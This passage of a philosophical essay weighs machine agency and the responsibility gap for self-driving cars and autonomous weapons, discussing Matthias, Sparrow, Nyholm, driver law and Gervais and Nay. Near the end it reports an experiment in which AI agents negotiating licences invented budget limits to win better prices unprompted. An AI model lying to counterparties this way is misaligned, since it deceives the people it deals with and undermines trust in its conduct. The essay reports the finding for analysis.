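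| Planning | None of its own: people plan the route | Some: it chooses routes and manoeuvres with later steps in view |
| Acting for reasons | None | Perhaps some belief-like states, but no reflection on reasons |

Dung's efficacy scores are a little odd because a system scores lower if a human supervises and corrects it. This implies that the US Navy made its missiles less agentic by fitting a satellite link. But a surgeon doesn't become less of an agent because a senior colleague is watching. Supervision seems to be evidence of who else may be responsible, rather than of how much the agent itself can do.

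On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An old missile that nobody can redirect scores higher than a monitored self-driving taxi on efficacy but lower on the other four dimensions, so neither has more agency overall. That seems right, because people who ask which is more of an agent usually care about one particular dimension.

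Agency varies in several ways, but the capacity to act in pursuit of goals is the common core. Dung's scheme can't persuade someone who thinks agency requires consciousness, because he deliberately leaves consciousness out. One of his reasons is that agency would otherwise be as hard to investigate as consciousness. Leaving consciousness out makes the scheme more useful, but it isn't evidence that unconscious things can act.

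### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004, the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
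2. If a machine changes its own rules as it works, its manufacturer and its operator can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Matthias supports the first premise with examples of ordinary products. A manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the product will do. If the user burns her house down with a candle that works normally, she is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

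To support the second premise, Matthias imagines an office tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it can't improve without making some mistakes, and nobody programmed this mistake. Matthias more or less takes the fourth premise for granted, because he is concerned with the people involved.

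The second premise fits neither machine perfectly. Matthias lists missile targeting systems among the machines that act out of their makers' sight. But when a cruise missile goes astray because a waste heap isn't on its map, engineers can explain the miss, and whoever should have updated the map may be to blame. Waymo's cars stop learning before they reach the road, but nobody can tell from the numbers in a trained network how it will respond to an unfamiliar street.

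Matthias's argument also depends heavily on the words "in a particular situation". A company may be unable to predict that one of its cars will hit a certain cyclist on Tuesday, yet know that its cars sometimes misjudge cyclists at dusk. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for harm without having known whether it would happen. A man who fires a rifle over a crowd is responsible if he hits someone, even though he didn't know whom he would hit, if anyone.

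Nyholm makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Anyone who chooses to use it, knowing that she can't predict or control it, is responsible for the harm it does. He concludes that unpredictability can't create a responsibility gap unless the machine is also an agent in some substantial sense.

If a company has taken every reasonable precaution and its car still injures someone, however, perhaps nobody is to blame. This can also happen with machines that don't learn. In an example from Matthias, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases much more common, which would be a serious problem, though not an entirely new one.

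Compensation, such as an insurance payment, may not be enough for the victims because it can't satisfy a wish to see someone punished. Nyholm reports John Danaher's worry about a "retribution gap", in which people have this wish but nobody deserves punishment.

### Deaths that nobody answers for

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There is no malfunction. The aircraft knows what it is doing and has reasons, for example that guarding prisoners would be expensive. If a human pilot did this, he would face trial for a war crime. The argument is:

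1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the people it kills.
2. The designers aren't responsible, because they can't fully predict or control what the weapon will choose to do.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because her orders don't fully determine what it attacks.
4. The weapon isn't responsible, because it can't suffer from any punishment.
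5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks that if nobody has to answer for killing a soldier, we are treating the soldier like vermin, and that the soldier's family are entitled to know who killed him and why.

In this argument, Sparrow is worried about future systems that would form their own beliefs and values and learn from experience, not about today's cruise missiles. He calls cruise missiles autonomous to a very limited degree, but he thinks "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise.

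The second and third premises rest on Sparrow's view that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, which seems false. If a woman hires an assassin, he decides for himself whether to take the job, and both of them are responsible for the murder. Sparrow could reply that the woman wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer wanted the aircraft to attack soldiers who were still fighting. But if the officer knew that the aircraft might bomb prisoners, she is like someone who lets a vicious dog loose near a playground. She escapes blame only if she had no reason to expect anything of the kind.

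Sparrow also says that anti-personnel mines violate his first premise, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. A mine pursues no goal and isn't an agent on any of the usual definitions, except the very broad one that counts salt water as an agent. So at least part of his worry has nothing to do with machine agency. The people who lay a minefield are clearly responsible for laying it, but nobody decides who each victim will be, and that could be true of even a very simple weapon.

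In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he has overlooked a solution. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would give the dead soldier's family someone to hold to account. It wouldn't make that person guilty, any more than a father becomes guilty of his son's burglary by offering to go to prison for it. But a general who had accepted this responsibility would probably be more careful about which robots she sent out.

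### People who start, supervise and manage

Nyholm rejects the assumption that these machines act on their own. He compares two children. A girl is playing with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her. A boy is raking leaves because his father told him to, and his father is watching to see that he does it properly. Nyholm says the girl is acting individually, while the boy and his father are collaborating, even if the boy does nearly all the work.

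Nyholm thinks the car is like the boy. The passenger decides where it goes, lawmakers and designers decide how it should drive, and people can stop it or change its software if they don't like the result. Military robots likewise serve their commanders' goals. If an adult directs a bank robbery while a child holds the gun, we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks we should treat people who work with machines in the same way. Somebody builds a military robot and somebody sends it to the battlefield. There might be a real gap in responsibility if it appeared there without anyone having built or sent it.

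This is a good reply to the claim that no human is involved closely enough to be responsible. But the child in the bank escapes blame because he isn't yet a responsible agent, not because of the collaboration. If two adults had robbed the bank under the same arrangement, both would be guilty. The car escapes blame for the same reason as the child.

For Nyholm, the harder question is which humans are responsible. He suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. In May 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck and crashed into it, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", and Nyholm finds it reasonable to hold a person responsible if he is supervising the car and can take over. After one of its self-driving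 cars collided with a bus that February, Google accepted some responsibility.

In a driverless taxi, nearly all of Nyholm's questions point to the company. The passenger may be asleep in the back.

The reply gets weaker as supervision decreases. Nyholm counts engineers as supervisors if they monitor how the cars perform and update the software when dissatisfied. But suppose the boy's father is at work, hears in the evening that his son hit a neighbour with the rake, and makes a new rule. He is still responsible for the boy in some ways, but he wasn't supervising the raking. An engineer who corrects the software after a crash had no more control over the crash than the father had over the rake.

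Closer supervision may be impossible. Matthias points out that a machine may have better information than the person watching it, or may handle too many things too fast for that person to follow, like a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Some machines, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, are useful because no expert is available to check them. Sparrow expects the pace of battle to make human approval a disadvantage, which will tempt armies to drop it. Nyholm cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who argue that if a car rarely makes mistakes, it is unfair to expect its user to stay alert enough to catch one.

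Even when nobody can supervise a machine, somebody decided to release it that way. Responsibility then depends less on what people did at the moment of the harm than on whether that decision was reasonable. This test works as long as that decision can be identified.

It works less well for the robot that carries a sleeping woman towards the 25th century. Suppose that, long after her death, another robot persuades it to take on a new mission, and it crushes a traveller while carrying that mission out. She started the robot, but nobody supervises or manages it now, and she may have been unable to foresee the new mission. Nyholm accepts that there can be genuine responsibility gaps when people have lost control of a machine, but denies that we should model our view of ordinary cars and weapons on such cases.

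### Agents that nobody can blame

Suppose a self-driving taxi squeezes past a cyclist and almost knocks her off her bike. She had predicted that it would squeeze past, because she took it to want to turn right and to believe it had room. Her prediction was correct, so the taxi passes the predictive test. She bangs on its roof and shouts that it should have waited.

A human driver could respond to the cyclist's complaint by saying that he hadn't seen her, or by arguing that she had drifted out of her lane. He might also realise that he had frightened her, and leave more room the next day for a man on a horse. The self-driving taxi does none of these things. If the company hears about the incident, its engineers may retrain the software to give cyclists more space. But then the engineers, not the taxi, have understood the complaint, and they have adjusted the taxi much as a mechanic adjusts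 a brake.

Nyholm's last kind of agency matters a lot for blame. A three-year-old who pushes his sister off a chair to get a biscuit is pursuing a goal, and his parents could have predicted the push, but nobody thinks he is as much to blame as an adult would be. His parents may tell him off, but partly to turn him into someone who can understand why it was wrong.

According to Matthias, calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. A car might come quite close to meeting the first condition, since its records could show that it expected a bus to give way. That would explain why it pulled out, but it wouldn't address the criticism that pulling out was too risky given such uncertain evidence.

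The difference also appears in Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025). He says that an AI system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, which is close to the predictive criterion. He thinks a person also needs several other abilities, including the ability to evaluate her own aims and change herself. At the time, he knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this ability.

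An apology alone would mean little, since it would be easy to make a taxi apologise. We would need to see whether criticism reliably changed how the taxi drove, for the reason the critic gave, and in situations the critic hadn't mentioned. If it did, and the taxi sometimes gave good arguments for ignoring a complaint, Nyholm's definition would not obviously exclude it. Sparrow would still object that the taxi couldn't suffer from punishment. But people blame the dead, whom nobody can punish, so the ability to suffer from punishment seems to be a condition for punishment and not for blame.

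### Who counts as the driver

The law has had to deal with these distinctions because so many traffic rules mention a driver. A human driver steers the car, has to obey the traffic laws, goes to court if he breaks them, and often pays for the damage. With a self-driving car, different parties can have these jobs.

Google asked the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, how federal safety standards would apply to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In February 2016, NHTSA replied that it accepted that none of the occupants could drive such a car, and that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver under several standards. The braking standard still required a foot-operated control, which the software could not operate, so Google would have needed an exemption or a change to the rule.

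The letter is sometimes taken as official recognition that a computer can be a driver, which is true only in a narrow sense. NHTSA was deciding how to apply equipment rules, such as where a warning light must go so that the driver can see it. It didn't say that the software could commit an offence or owe anyone money.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's jobs more systematically. Before a car can qualify as self-driving, a company or other body must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. Anyone sitting where they could take control is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. They generally can't be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives itself, but they must take over if the car properly signals them to. If a car is meant to travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

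The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A court can therefore convict people for hiding safety information about a car without deciding what, if anything, the car intended.

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. In a driverless taxi, it isn't obvious whether the operator is the company or the passenger who presses the start button. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, deals with part of this problem. From July 2026, it allows police who see a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has to respond to it.

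None of these three legal approaches depends on whether the car is really an agent. American regulators called the software a driver without blaming it, and the British and Californian laws make a company answerable for the driving without implying that the company drove the car.

### Whether talk of agency protects companies

Some critics think that calling machines agents makes it harder to hold companies to account. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that such talk diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and use these systems for their own purposes. He prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving", because people outside the car set the goals and the rules.

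Saying that "the car decided to pull out" can give the false impression that nobody else decided anything, although engineers chose what to reward in training and managers chose when to release the software. Nearly twenty years after he described the responsibility gap, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

But Rehak's argument that the machines aren't agents is weaker. He builds conscious decision and responsibility into his definition of agency, so a machine that lacks them can't be an agent, no matter how it pursues its goals. He also says that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, which is hard to reconcile with a car that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk and brakes because of the forecast.

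The legal scholars Gervais and Nay take the opposite view in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They think responsibility is more likely to disappear if courts treat a machine's behaviour as legally meaningless, because everyone involved can then use the machine's autonomy as an excuse. They propose that courts sometimes treat its conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people and companies behind it. The machine itself would have no rights and bear no blame.

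They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what goes on in someone's mind. In a well-known American case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and behaviour had reasonably convinced the buyer that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, even though corporations have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge or intentions to them.

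Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The taxi rates highly on most of these. It chooses its own manoeuvres, finds a way round a fallen tree, encourages trust in its passengers, contains networks that are hard to interpret, and drives among pedestrians. The missile persists towards its target and is dangerous, but it shows little initiative, and engineers can explain most of what it does.

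Of Gervais and Nay's factors, only initiative and persistence look like evidence of agency. Sealing a thermostat in a box that can't be opened, or installing it in a nursery, doesn't make it more purposeful. Gervais and Nay accept this, since they say the factors justify treating behaviour as intentional for particular legal purposes but don't establish what the machine is. A court using their factors could therefore find a taxi's conduct intentional in a compensation case but not in a criminal trial. This is reasonable as a way of deciding who should pay, though it would make little sense if the court were trying to discover a fact about the taxi.

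They also ran two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the experimenters sabotaged the work with missing software, corrupted files and other faults. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of AI agents negotiated software licences 100 times, and some invented budget limits to get a better price without being told to. The experiments are modest evidence about machines in general, because the tasks were narrow and an AI programming tool largely designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation, and they provide no direct evidence about cars.

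Gervais and Nay use the results mainly against the people who deploy such systems. Someone is reckless if she consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if she didn't foresee exactly how the harm would happen. The better known it is that these systems persist and improvise, the harder it is for a company to claim that it didn't know the risk. On this argument, evidence that a machine is good at pursuing goals strengthens the case against its owner.

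The two crashes of 2016 also suggest that talk of agency and avoiding blame don't always go together. Tesla's statement described the customer, who had died, as in control, rather than crediting the car with a decision. This made the car sound like a tool and the customer responsible. A company can deflect blame by exaggerating what either its machine or its customer does. "The car decided" excuses the company only if nobody else can be responsible for what an agent decides, and the example of the woman who hired the assassin shows that somebody else can be.
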